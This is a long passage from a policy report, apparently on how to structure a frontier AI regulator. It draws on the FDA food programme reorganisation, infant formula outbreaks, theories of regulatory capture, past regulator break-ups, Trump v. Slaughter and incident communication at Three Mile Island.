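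The Commission still formally makes the decisions, but the people who read companies' files, draft the questions and run the tests work for the ministry. If the minister moves the two best engineers to a project he cares about more, the Commission can object but cannot order them back, because its members have neither line authority over the staff nor authority over the budget.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A ministry already has the payroll, lawyers and computer systems that a new office would need before it could inspect anyone. Two public bodies bidding for the same few engineers would also waste money. The arrangement may work well for routine complaints, such as those about a recruitment tool.

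A ministry's control over the Polish Commission's staff and budget is harder to defend when the government has a stake in the Commission's decision. EU law requires national authorities to act independently and governments to give them adequate money and staff. A ministry that wanted a favourable decision on a system it had bought could leave a vacancy open until the deadline had passed and blame the budget, without giving the Commission an illegal order. The Polish parliament could prevent most of this without creating a separate office, by giving the Commission its own line in the state budget and the right to choose and keep its staff.

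## What the FDA's food programme shows about divided authority

Poland's arrangement is too new to have a record, but the FDA's food programme can help show whether separating policy from inspection and budget weakens accountability. For years, one part of the agency wrote food policy while another inspected the factories and spent most of the food budget. The agency reorganised after an infant formula crisis in 2022.

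### Before the reorganisation

The Center for Food Safety and Applied Nutrition wrote the FDA's food policy. The inspectors worked for a field office, the Office of Regulatory Affairs, which also inspected drug and medical device makers. By the time of the crisis, the FDA also had a deputy commissioner for food policy and response, who was supposed to deal with food safety problems but did not run the centre or the field office. Only the Commissioner had authority over all three, and he was also responsible for drugs, vaccines, medical devices and tobacco.

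In 2022 the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit body that Congress created to support the FDA, convened an expert panel to review the food programme. The panel found that food took up 62 per cent of the field office's budget in fiscal 2021. Even so, the head of food policy could not give orders to that office's managers.

At the FDA, the deputy commissioner and the director of the food centre each had authority over different parts of food safety, and neither was responsible for the whole programme, according to Food Safety News' *Some question FDA commissioner's plan for reorganization of agency's regulatory office* (2023). The invented Administrator for AI Safety had much the same problem with her inspectors, although nobody else claimed her role.

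The food programme had a governance board, but the panel found that officials used it more to stop initiatives than to advance them. This is predictable when any office on a board can block a proposal and none can force one through. In a letter to the FDA published by the Senate HELP Committee (2023), four Republican senators also highlighted the panel's finding that the agency struggled to make policy decisions at all.

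### The infant formula failures

In February 2022 the FDA warned parents not to use certain powdered formula from Abbott's factory in Sturgis, Michigan. Abbott stopped production there and recalled some products while the FDA inspected the plant, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved*, an audit by the health department's inspector general. A nationwide shortage of formula followed.

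The FDA could have known about problems at the factory a year earlier. A worker there complained to the Labor Department, which took three days to forward the email to the correct FDA address. In February 2021 a staff member who managed that inbox accidentally archived it. Nobody found it until a reporter asked for it in June 2022 (Shastri, 2024).

A second whistleblower complaint arrived in October 2021, and staff took four months to refer it to senior leaders. Consumer Reports' *HHS audit finds FDA's flawed organizational structure and inadequate procedures* reports that one inspection began 102 days after a whistleblower complaint. The FDA had no time limit for starting its most urgent inspections.

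The lost email had little to do with who reported to whom. One of several people sharing an inbox made a mistake, which could have happened just as easily under a single head of food. A better system for handling complaints would be a more direct remedy than changing the reporting lines.

The 102 days are harder to explain. The food centre could not send the inspectors itself, which may have added to the delay. But the Commissioner could have set a deadline for urgent inspections without moving staff between offices, and a single head of food who set no deadline might also have been slow.

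The division did its clearest harm when Frank Yiannas, then the deputy commissioner for food policy and response, received key whistleblower information later than the director of the food centre did. He told Food Safety News that the split between their offices helped slow the FDA's response. Yiannas had an interest in making this argument, since he wanted his successor to have more power than he had held. But the failure is specific and easy to understand, because staff with urgent news had two senior food officials to tell.

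Consumer Reports blamed both the FDA's structure and its procedures for the slow response, but the facts it cites from the audit mostly concern procedures. Its emphasis on structure is not surprising, because it belonged to a coalition that had spent more than a year asking the FDA to restructure.

### The panel's options

The panel's December 2022 report set out five possible structures and gave drawbacks for each. The most drastic would have moved food out of the FDA into a separate agency within the health department. Another would have kept food in the FDA but put a deputy commissioner in direct charge of food policy and the field office's food work.

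A separate agency would have had a head whose only job was food, but it would have taken a long time to set up, and the government would have had to divide a field office that also inspected many other products. The deputy commissioner option avoided a new agency but still required the FDA to divide the field office or give some of its managers two bosses.

The panel's work also produced the idea of a Chief Foods Officer, who would speak for the food programme but have no operational role. This officer could have ended the confusion about whom reporters should call. But in a crisis like the one at Abbott, she would have had to explain the delay of an inspection she had no power to order, and Congress would have learned little by questioning her.

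### The dispute over line authority

An unusually broad coalition asked for the deputy commissioner option, in which one deputy commissioner would have direct line authority over all the main parts of the food programme. The coalition included Consumer Reports, the Environmental Working Group and STOP Foodborne Illness, which represents victims of food poisoning, as well as trade associations for packaged, frozen and fresh food and an association of state and local food officials.

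A single chief would also be useful to industry, because a company that deals with one office for policy and another for inspections can receive conflicting instructions.

Commissioner Robert Califf's first plan, announced on 31 January 2023, created a deputy commissioner for human foods but left the inspectors in the field office. Michael Taylor, deputy commissioner for foods from 2010 to 2016, called it a step in the right direction. But he said in Food Safety News' *Commissioner details his plan to revamp organization, supervision at FDA* (2023) that the programme would stay fragmented without direct line management. He also questioned whether the new deputy would control the programme's funding, according to PBS's *FDA announces overhaul of food program to protect consumers and food supply*.

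The coalition objected more strongly after Califf gave an update on 28 February. *FDA Gives Update on Human Foods Program Restructuring* (Henderson, 2023) reports that the coalition's members thought he had chosen "matrix management", in which staff report to more than one supervisor. Roberta Wagner of the Consumer Brands Association, who had worked at the FDA for more than 20 years, said she had seen this approach hold back food safety work there. Steve Mandernach, who led the association of food officials, said it prevented accountability and would put off good candidates for the job.

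Taylor's old post was part of the dispute. The four senators wrote that the deputy commissioner post, as it existed from 2010 to 2019, "lacked the power needed" to manage food oversight, while Food Safety News described the chain of command under Taylor as clear. Both could be partly right, because a deputy can be clearly in charge and still be unable to direct the inspectors. This fits what Taylor said in June 2023, that it remained to be seen whether the new deputy would have "both the formal and practical authority" over the field office's leaders and resources.

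By then Califf had expanded his plan. The field office would lose its eight food laboratories and the compliance staff who decide how to respond when a company breaks the rules. Both would move to the new Human Foods Program. The new deputy would oversee all food budgets, including the field office's. Food safety lawyer Bill Marler welcomed the plan in *Good on Ya, Commissioner Califf*. He also reproduced a directive from the House Appropriations Committee, which wanted a deputy with "full line authority" over the food centre and other food activities.

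Yiannas thought the plan still fell short because the deputy needed authority over food staff as well as the money. He also worried that the agency's emergency managers would move into the field office. The Human Foods Program would have its own outbreak office, so two offices under different heads would have to work together during an outbreak.

In *Credit where credit is due*, Taylor partly approved of the reform. He still wanted food inspectors to report to the head of the food programme, but he thought the plan moved strongly towards a unified structure because it put the laboratories, the state partnership office and most of the field office's headquarters food staff under one accountable leader. He thought it made a change of culture possible "but not inevitable". This seems fair. The inspectors were important, but the FDA could remove many of the old disputes without moving the inspectors.

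There was also a case for leaving the inspectors where they were. The field office covers every product the FDA regulates, and a separate food inspectorate would have needed some of the same managers and support staff. Califf, Jones and Rogers argued on the day the reorganisation took effect that an agency-wide inspections office would help investigators work with experts from across the FDA. Inspectors who don't report to the head of food may also be more willing to find that a food rule is not working. But these advantages don't help much when the head of food needs an urgent inspection and the inspectors are busy with a drug factory.

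### What changed in October 2024

The reorganisation took effect on 1 October 2024 and affected more than 8,000 employees. Jim Jones, named deputy commissioner in August 2023, took charge of the Human Foods Program. The field office became the Office of Inspections and Investigations under its own associate commissioner, Michael Rogers. The FDA described the new food programme as "unified" (FDA, 2024).

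The FDA's food programme did not have a unified design in the sense used here, because its inspectors answered to Rogers. *Office of Human Food Inspectorate* (2024), part of the FDA's staff manual, places them in the inspections office, which issues the instructions for their work and "coordinates" with the deputy commissioner.

The deputy commissioner nevertheless gained considerable influence over what the inspectors do. According to FDA's *Office of Compliance Operations and Implementation* (2024), a unit in the food programme oversees field assignments and the tools for scheduling inspections. The inspectorate works with the food programme to set inspection goals that fit the inspectorate's capacity.

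| Power | Who has held it since October 2024 |
|---|---|
| Making food policy | Deputy commissioner |
| Running the food laboratories | Deputy commissioner |
| Issuing inspection assignments | Deputy commissioner's compliance office |
| Commanding the inspectors | Associate commissioner for inspections |
| Deciding what happens after an inspection | Mainly the compliance office, though the inspectorate closes cases that need no action and some that rely on voluntary correction |
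| Dividing the food programme's own money | Deputy commissioner |
| Deciding how much food money goes to inspections | Deputy commissioner, according to the FDA's organisation chart |
| Setting funds and posts for each food inspection unit | Inspections office |

### Who controls the food money

The FDA publicly described the new post as having broad powers. In June 2023 it promised the deputy commissioner "oversight of all budget and resource allocations" for food, including the field office's. When it named Jones two months later, it said he would provide executive leadership over resource allocation. FDA's *Human Foods Program Organization Chart* (2024) went further and gave the deputy "full authority" over the programme, including food resources in the inspections office.

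The staff manual, which sets out what each office does, is less clear. FDA's *Office of the Deputy Commissioner for Human Foods* (2024) gives the deputy "leadership and strategic direction" over food activities across the agency, including inspections. This could include the power to move money, but the entry does not specify whether it does.

The food programme and the inspections office each have budget staff, and their duties overlap. FDA's *Division of Budget and Planning* (2024) describes a division in the food programme that allocates all the programme's resources according to risk and carries out its annual spending plan. FDA's *Division of Financial Operations* (2024) lists the duties of the inspections office's budget staff, who prepare that office's annual budget estimates. A special branch sets funding and staffing levels for each unit that works on human and animal food. These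 staff deal with the FDA's central Office of Operations, and the entry does not mention the deputy commissioner.

The documents could both be right if the deputy commissioner decides how much food money the inspections office receives and what its priorities should be, and the inspections office then turns that money into posts. The deputy would then have full budget authority over the food programme's own offices and a strong say over the total for inspections, but no control over individual inspections posts. The manual entries give no rule for settling disagreements between the two offices, so these would presumably go to the Commissioner.

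Suppose the deputy wants 40 inspectors to leave vegetable farms and visit infant formula factories. He can make formula the priority, issue the assignment and, if the chart is correct, move money to pay for it, but he cannot order the inspectors to go. If the associate commissioner replies that only 15 of them know how to inspect a formula factory, the deputy must accept that answer, negotiate or ask the Commissioner to overrule it.

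In February 2023 Jennifer McEntire of the International Fresh Produce Association noticed that the FDA planned to empower the deputy "along with" the head of the field office to oversee resources. She took this to mean that authority would be divided and, judging by the manual, she was largely right.

The reform still made accountability clearer. If a food rule is bad, a laboratory is slow or a dangerous factory is missing from the list of priorities, Congress can now hold the deputy commissioner responsible. Before 2024 he could reasonably have blamed another office for at least some of these failures. Responsibility for a late inspection is still harder to assign, because the deputy commissioner could say he had issued the assignment and the associate commissioner could say he did not have enough trained staff.

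### The layoffs of 2025

The new structure had been running for less than five months when the Trump administration dismissed 89 people from the food programme in February 2025. Jones resigned in protest. Food Safety Magazine also reports a spending freeze at the FDA in March. That month the health department proposed cutting the agency's workforce by about 3,500 as part of a government-wide plan to downsize and reorganise, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

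Jones had authority over resource allocation but could not keep his own staff. The coalition and the FDA had argued for more than a year about whether he would control the inspectors, but officials above the agency made the more important decisions. Even full line authority over the inspectors would not have protected his staff, because the department could still have dismissed them.

Jones's resignation made it easier for the public to see who was responsible for the cuts, although he could not reverse them. He was a senior official with a clear job, and he gave a reason for leaving. His departure would probably have attracted less attention if three officials had shared the programme.

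Kyle Diamantas, a food and beverage lawyer, replaced Jones as acting deputy commissioner. Food Safety Tech reports that the FDA's website listed him as having authority over all the programme's operations, including resource allocation. The post had therefore kept its formal powers, but he had fewer staff to carry out his decisions.

The inspectors stayed in the separate office. Food Safety Magazine's *Ep. 201. Mick Dutcher* (September 2025) introduced the official who led the human and animal food inspectorates there.

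The inspections office had too few people even before these cuts. GAO's *Food Safety* (January 2025) found that the FDA had missed its inspection targets since 2018, and FDA officials said they needed more inspectors. Foreign inspections were much further behind. In 2019, its best year, the agency inspected 1,727 foreign facilities against a target of 19,200.

No reporting line can make up for a gap that large. New inspectors can take two to three years to train fully, so someone hired the day the reorganisation took effect might only have finished training between October 2026 and October 2027. A deputy commissioner with full control of the inspectors could have chosen better which factories to visit first, but inspectors would still not have visited most of the foreign ones.

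### ByHeart and Nara Organics

The reorganised programme soon faced another infant formula emergency. On 8 November 2025 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced an investigation into botulism among babies who had drunk ByHeart formula. Infant botulism is a rare illness in which bacteria produce a nerve toxin in a baby's gut. ByHeart recalled two batches that day and all its formula three days later. By 10 December the CDC had counted 51 babies with suspected or confirmed botulism in 19 states. All were hospitalised and none had died.

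A second botulism outbreak, linked to formula from Nara Organics, followed in 2026.

The reform is better judged by how quickly officials recognised the danger and acted on it than by the outbreaks themselves, because dangerous formula can reach babies under any reporting structure. The outbreaks still look bad for the reform, since the FDA had cited the formula shortages of 2022 as a reason for it.

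ByHeart recalled all its products within three days of the first announcement, which is fast. But the CDC later counted a baby who had fallen ill in December 2023, almost two years before the announcement and ten months before the reorganisation took effect. Rare illnesses scattered across many states are hard to connect, and putting the inspectors under the deputy commissioner might not have helped anyone notice the pattern.

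Some of the failures were also outside the FDA. A supplier's incomplete customer list contributed, because investigators cannot warn a company if they do not know it bought a suspect ingredient. In December 2025 the FDA sent warning letters to four large retailers that had left recalled ByHeart formula on their shelves. A single head of food could have pressed the supplier and the retailers harder, but so could the compliance office that the reform had already put under the deputy commissioner.

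The staff cuts may have mattered more. A programme that has lost experts has fewer people to notice an unusual cluster of illnesses, trace an ingredient and check that shops have obeyed a recall. The ByHeart investigation also began during a government shutdown. These effects are difficult to separate from the effect of leaving the inspectors in another office.

### The limits of the FDA case

The FDA case has no comparison group. The ideal comparison would be a similar agency that went through the same layoffs and outbreaks, but whose inspectors reported to the head of its food programme. European food agencies are not close substitutes because they divide assessment, policy and inspection differently.

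Comparing the FDA before and after October 2024 is also difficult because the agency moved its laboratories and compliance staff, appointed a new leader and began to pilot an online complaint form at about the same time. If complaints now reach senior officials faster, the form might have contributed more than the deputy commissioner. The layoffs also began before most of these changes could have had much effect.

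Counting outbreaks would not settle the matter, because two in successive years are too few to show a trend. Also, an agency that gets better at linking illnesses will find more outbreaks even if food is no more dangerous.

The evidence on what happened inside the agency before the reform is stronger. Yiannas heard important information late, and a board that required the food offices to agree became a place to block proposals. Critics of divided authority would predict these problems, and both arose mainly because the agency lacked one person in charge below the Commissioner. There is weaker evidence that inspectors must also report to that person. Taylor and the coalition made a good argument for it, but the FDA never tried it.

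In September 2023 the four senators asked the FDA to track, among other things, how often it completed follow-up inspections on time and how many recall notices it released within a day. GAO found in January 2025 that the agency still had no goals or measures for whether its inspections were keeping food safe. In the Abbott case, four months passed before a complaint reached senior leaders, and 102 days passed before an inspection began. If the FDA published both intervals for every serious complaint, Congress could see whether they were getting shorter and, if not, which official to question.

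## Whether a single regulator is easier to capture or control

A coalition wanted the FDA to have one head of food so that Congress would know whom to question, but a company or a president would then also know whom to pressure.

A regulator is captured by industry when it comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Political control is a separate danger, in which a president or minister uses the regulator for purposes outside the law, such as punishing a company that criticised him or sparing one that supports him. Ordinary direction by elected leaders is not a failure, because voters chose them to set priorities.

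Measures against industry capture can make political control easier. A president who can dismiss the regulator at any time can remove one who has grown too close to industry, but also one who refuses an improper order. In Faure-Grimaud and Martimort's (2003) model, an agency's independence makes it harder for politicians to deter capture, but also harder for the next government to move policy towards its own preferences.

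### Why an agency neglects one of its tasks

Officials rarely earn large bonuses for results, so they care a good deal about their reputation and their next job. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) explains how this can lead even an honest official to neglect part of her work.

Suppose the result of a task equals an official's talent multiplied by her effort. If outsiders expect her to ignore the task, they can't judge her talent from a poor result, so they don't hold it against her and she has no career reason to try. If they expect her to work hard at it, they see a good result as a sign of talent, so effort helps her career. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Tirole's example is a school where maths and Latin are equally hard and equally worthwhile. If universities select on maths grades, students neglect Latin, and universities can then learn little about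 ability from Latin grades.

The problem is worse when one task is hard to measure. Tirole notes that a postal service can cut its costs without slowing delivery, but will probably make more mistakes. Similarly, an agency that both promoted and regulated AI could count export sales every quarter, but not the attacks its safety rules had prevented. Its officials might favour sales even if no company influenced them.

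*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) developed this into a model of government agencies. It found that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing. Specialisation strengthens those incentives.

Writing a safety rule, inspecting a developer and paying for the inspection all serve the same mission, so the theory is a weak argument against giving all three to one regulator, though it is a good argument against making a safety regulator promote the industry. The theory could still apply inside a unified regulator if its head found it easier to show Congress many new rules than thorough inspections.

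### The price of winning over two regulators

Tirole argues that capture arises because a regulator knows things about a firm that Congress and voters do not, which gives the firm a reason to influence what she reports. One remedy is to replace her judgement with fixed rules, but this would remove the discretion that Wills thinks supervising frontier AI requires.

Another remedy is to divide the work. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks and sources of information among several self-interested regulators can reduce their freedom to collude with a firm. Their result holds when the regulators offer the firm secret deals that it would accept whatever its true costs or other private circumstances.

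Whether a company gains from winning over regulators can depend on the voting rule, as an example invented for this report shows. Suppose Calder would gain 100 from a lenient finding about its model and must spend 60 to win over each regulator. It might spend the money on lobbying or well-paid jobs for former officials rather than on bribes.

| Who can grant the lenient finding | Calder must spend | Calder's net gain |
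|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 60 | 40 |
| Two regulators, who must both agree | 120 | −20 |
| Either of two regulators, acting alone | 60 | 40 |

Capture becomes unprofitable only if both regulators must approve. If either can act alone, Calder may be better off than with a single regulator, because it can approach whichever is more sympathetic. Even when both must approve, capture is profitable once the gain exceeds 120, and a leading model could be worth far more to its developer than the cost of influencing two small offices.

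Requiring two approvals also makes it easier to block a model for bad reasons. A rival that wanted Calder 3 off the market, or a president who disliked Calder, would have to win over only one of the regulators.

The bills in Congress differ on whether a developer would have to influence one body or two. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would face a verifier's tests and then need the government's approval, so it might have to influence both. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a dangerous model could stay on sale if either the verifier or the Commerce Secretary were lenient, because the verifier might never report the danger and the Secretary could ignore a report.

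It may also help to have different officials monitor a risky firm before and after an accident. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) modelled this separation in *The Public Management of Risk* and found that it made an investigation after an accident more likely and helped to prevent capture. This adds to the case for an outside investigator that BSE suggested, because a company gains less from winning over the official who clears its model if someone else will examine any failure.

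### Four regulators that governments broke up

Governments have often responded to a regulatory failure by splitting or moving the regulator. Carrigan's doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), describes the first three cases in the table.

| Regulator | What it combined | What went wrong | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Promoting nuclear power and ensuring its safety | Years of complaints that its safety programmes were too weak | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate energy research agency, under a 1974 law |
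| US Minerals Management Service | Leasing offshore areas, collecting oil and gas revenue, and regulating drilling | The Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill in 2010 | Three bodies, one for each task, by October 2011 |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Safety regulation, inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | The Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 | A new regulator attached to the Environment Ministry in 2012 |
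| Britain's Financial Services Authority | Keeping banks sound and policing how firms treated customers | Bank failures and rescues in 2007 and 2008 | A regulator in the Bank of England for soundness and a separate one for conduct, in 2013 |

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the earlier enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator, despite the American nuclear split. The commission also thought the regulator was too preoccupied with licensing plants. Although it worried about the industry's influence, it wanted a more unified regulator and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Carter kept the commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

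Japan is the clearest example of capture. A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the company that owned the plant. In 2016 a review mission from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Japan's new regulator had shown independence and openness, but needed better inspections and more technical skill. A government can move a regulator to another ministry in a year or two, but it takes longer to train inspectors who know as much as the company does.

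The British regulator did not have to promote banks, and both of its main tasks were regulatory. In its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland, it said it had paid too little attention to the bank's capital and access to cash. It had given more priority to conduct, and politicians had pressed it to regulate with a light touch. The lack of attention to capital and cash fits the theory about neglected tasks, but a government could apply political pressure to two regulators as easily as to one.

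Specialisation did not prevent a later failure. In 2020 an independent review by Elizabeth Gloster found that the new conduct regulator had not effectively supervised London Capital & Finance, whose collapse affected more than 11,000 investors. After the American drilling reform, the Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

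These reviews show that a new organisation can inherit its predecessor's habits, but they cannot show how the old regulators would have performed if governments had left them alone.

The government did not separate rule-writing from inspection in any of the four cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, both writes safety rules for reactors and inspects the reactors. The break-ups therefore support separating safety regulation from industry promotion or revenue collection, but they are not evidence against putting policy and inspection under one head.

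### Carrigan's study of competing mandates

Disasters attract attention to badly designed regulators, but similar regulators may work well without anyone noticing. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies using the White House budget office's ratings of more than 1,000 government programmes from 2002 to 2008. The ratings depended partly on whether programmes achieved their goals. He combined each agency's ratings into a score out of 100, giving more weight to larger programmes.

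Thirty-eight of the agencies had at least one regulatory programme and one with another purpose. They averaged 47.90, compared with 56.94 for the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points after adjusting for agencies' funding and political leanings, and about the same between agencies within the same department.

This is better evidence than a list of disasters, but it does not support the usual explanation for them, which is that agencies with two missions sacrifice regulation to the other mission. If that were so, their regulatory programmes should have scored worse, but those programmes averaged 49.00 and the others 48.23. Staff in these agencies were slightly less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but this explained only part of the gap.

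This evidence has limits. President George W. Bush's budget office produced the scores, and agencies with more conservative reputations tended to do better. The scores measured whether programmes met their stated goals, which is not the same as preventing rare accidents. Only 11 of the agencies were purely regulatory. The study compared different agencies rather than the same ones before and after a split, so it cannot show that splitting a regulator would improve it.

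Carrigan's account of the Minerals Management Service challenges the usual story more directly. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Stricter safety rules could reduce drilling and therefore revenue. The agency could also keep part of the rent companies paid for offshore leases.

But the revenue staff and the drilling regulators already worked mostly apart. According to University of Vermont (2021), the revenue programme operated mainly from Lakewood, Colorado, while most of the offshore staff worked on the Gulf of Mexico. The two programmes had separate chiefs, who both reported to the agency's director. Carrigan also points out that the rent came from leases that were not yet producing oil. Regulators motivated by money would therefore have had a reason to refuse drilling permits, not grant them. Congress also set the amount the agency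 could keep.

Much of the known misconduct was on the revenue side too, as Carrigan argued at a seminar described in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that revenue staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that two of them had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But drilling regulators at an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had also accepted meals and hunting trips from companies the office oversaw.

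The revenue programme also did not thrive at the regulators' expense. Congress criticised it far more often than it criticised the offshore programme, and gave it more money while the offshore programme lost out. The Interior Department had created the agency in 1982 partly because the previous revenue collector, a scientific body, was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The agency's leaders kept revenue separate to prevent further losses of that kind.

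Leasing and safety shared a division because the two agencies that previously handled them had duplicated some work and overlooked other tasks. Carrigan accepts that this created a possible conflict, but he thinks pressure from presidents, Congress and the public to produce more oil, which grew from the mid-1990s, had more influence on which goal took priority. Middlebury College's *Why Agencies Fail* similarly argues that officials who sped up BP's permit did what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected.

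The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) puts more blame on the industry's dealings with a weak regulator. It also quotes the national commission on the spill, which called the industry's management failures the "clear root cause". These explanations are hard to separate because the companies and many politicians wanted the same thing. If political pressure mattered as much as Carrigan thinks, dividing the agency into three would have left much of the problem unsolved.

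He concludes that agencies with several missions do worse on average, but that some tasks need so much coordination that dividing them could be worse still, so he stops short of recommending either combining or separating missions. For frontier AI, testing a model and interpreting the results seem to need that kind of coordination, while selling American models abroad and deciding whether they are safe do not.

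### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Slaughter sued. Members of at least eight independent agencies brought similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

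On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that officials who exercise his executive power must be removable at will. The majority reasoned that voters can hold the president responsible for the government only if he can choose who acts for him. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from such removal.

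The majority identified three executive powers at the FTC. The agency makes binding rules, it investigates companies and decides itself whether they committed violations, and it sues in federal court. A lead AI regulator would need at least some of these powers, so Congress probably could not protect the regulator's head from dismissal.

The ruling weakens the commission that ControlAI proposed. Staggered terms and a limit on each party's seats are meant to stop one president from controlling all the commissioners, but a president could now dismiss every member from the other party on his first day. He could dismiss a single director with a fixed term just as easily.

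Congress could still write the protection into a new law, but that might be risky. In earlier cases, the Court struck down the unlawful protection and left the agency's other powers intact, so Congress could try to create an independent AI regulator and end up with a powerful one under the president's control. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor objected that Congress had considered independence central when it created agencies like the FTC.

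The ruling also affects the risk of capture. Requiring two regulators to agree makes them harder to win over only if nobody can command both. If the president can replace either of them, a company might need to persuade only him. He would still have to dismiss officials openly, and the Senate would have to confirm permanent successors, so separate agencies may at least make his interference easier to see.

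Some exceptions may survive. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a member of the Federal Reserve's board. The administration had not given her a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) describes the ruling as narrow and based on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. An AI regulator could not claim that tradition.

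The *Slaughter* decision does not directly settle whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from removal. A chief AI inspector working under a removable head might therefore keep some protection, though Jones Day expects lawyers to argue that the president's removal power covers such posts too. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) lists the operation of the civil service among the matters the decision may have unsettled, so the job security of ordinary inspectors may now be less certain.

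A body that only gathers and publishes information might also fall outside the ruling. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress make laws. Congress already has the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. It might be able to create a similar office to test AI models and publish the results, if another body made the rules and gave the orders. A split design could then protect the testers in a way a unified one could not. But the Court has not decided how far this exception goes, and a body that could force companies to hand over their models would be harder to defend than one that relied on their consent.

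### The protections that remain

Funding from outside the annual budget protects a regulator mainly from Congress. The Federal Reserve funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In early 2025 the Bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request any money for the next quarter. Congress then lowered the limit on what the Bureau could request. An AI regulator with its own levy would face the same problem if its head did not want to spend the money. A legal duty to carry out a minimum number of inspections would make such a refusal easier to challenge.

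Fixed terms are now the weakest of these protections. People still expect an official to serve the full term, so an early dismissal attracts attention, but a president who doesn't mind that can ignore the term.

A duty to publish is more useful because it works against pressure from both companies and the White House. An official who gives a company a lenient finding must explain it. The administration could halt CAISI's publications because no law required them. If Congress set a deadline for publishing results, a similar halt would be unlawful. A compliant head could still publish a vague report, so the law would need to specify its contents, including how often each dangerous test succeeded. Some details would have to stay secret, and officials might use that exception too freely.

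Judicial review protects companies from political control more reliably than it protects the public from capture, because courts are better at stopping a regulator than at making it act. If a president had Calder 3 suspended because he disliked the company, Calder could ask a judge to examine the evidence. If he protected Calder instead, people who drink the water would have much more trouble forcing an inspection. The *Slaughter* majority repeated an earlier ruling that the executive branch decides how aggressively to pursue those who break the law.

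Thomas would protect his private board from partisan swings by giving its members staggered terms of more than four years, so some would outlast the president in office when they joined. But the president would control the supervisor that approves the board's rules. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the law, require it to give written reasons for its own rules, and let courts settle disputes.

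Even with those limits, the board would be harder for a president to control but easier for companies to capture. A president could not dismiss its members for being too strict with a favoured company, or for being too lenient. The supervisor could still step in if the president wanted it to.

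## Who speaks during an incident in food, nuclear power and aviation

A company or president with influence over a regulator can also influence what the regulator tells the public. This matters most in the first days of an incident, when people must decide whether to leave home or throw out food and can rarely check what officials tell them. A government can decide in advance who will speak, but each of the main arrangements has a weakness.

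| Arrangement | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| A single spokesperson gives all the government's statements of fact | Speed and consistency | Nobody corrects her if she is badly informed |
| Several bodies publish an agreed text | Consistency, and the expertise of each body | Delay, and wording that hides disagreement |
| Each body speaks for its own field | Expertise, and speed within each field | Contradictions, and subjects that no body covers |
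| An independent investigator alone releases findings | Credibility | Slow conclusions, and silence from the people who know the technology best |

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. Neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nor Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, had a specific plan for informing the public, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. The company was slow to confirm bad news, and within three days state and local officials and journalists no longer found it credible.

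By Friday morning, communications were so poor that the NRC's senior managers did not clearly understand conditions at the site. They still recommended an evacuation to state officials, based on information the Kemeny Commission called "fragmentary and partially erroneous". Communications improved only when Harold Denton, who ran the NRC office that licensed reactors, arrived and began reporting over a White House line.

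The governor and the White House agreed that Denton would issue all statements from the site about the plant's condition. Only the governor's office would comment on evacuation and other protective measures, and the White House would coordinate comment on federal relief.

The Kemeny Commission thought this agreement brought some order but left two gaps. Nobody was responsible for collecting and announcing information on radiation outside the plant, which was probably what residents most wanted to know. The agreement also gave the company no role in informing the public, although its staff knew the plant best. Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, chose to stay silent even when its officials believed others were giving out false information.

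Metropolitan Edison had tried to speak with one voice by telling staff to refer all questions to its public affairs office. Peter Sandman's *Speak with One Voice* (2006) recounts how reporters from the *Philadelphia Inquirer* got around this by noting licence plates in the company car park, tracing junior employees and ringing them at home. Many talked, but much of what they knew was incomplete or wrong because the company had seen little reason to brief people who were not supposed to speak.

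Explaining the accident also required more than one good spokesperson. The commission found that the NRC and the company had supplied too few technical briefers. Many reporters had no scientific training and struggled to understand radiation figures and the chances of a meltdown or a hydrogen explosion. Even so, when the commission analysed the sources quoted on the plant's condition, it found more reassuring statements than alarming ones.

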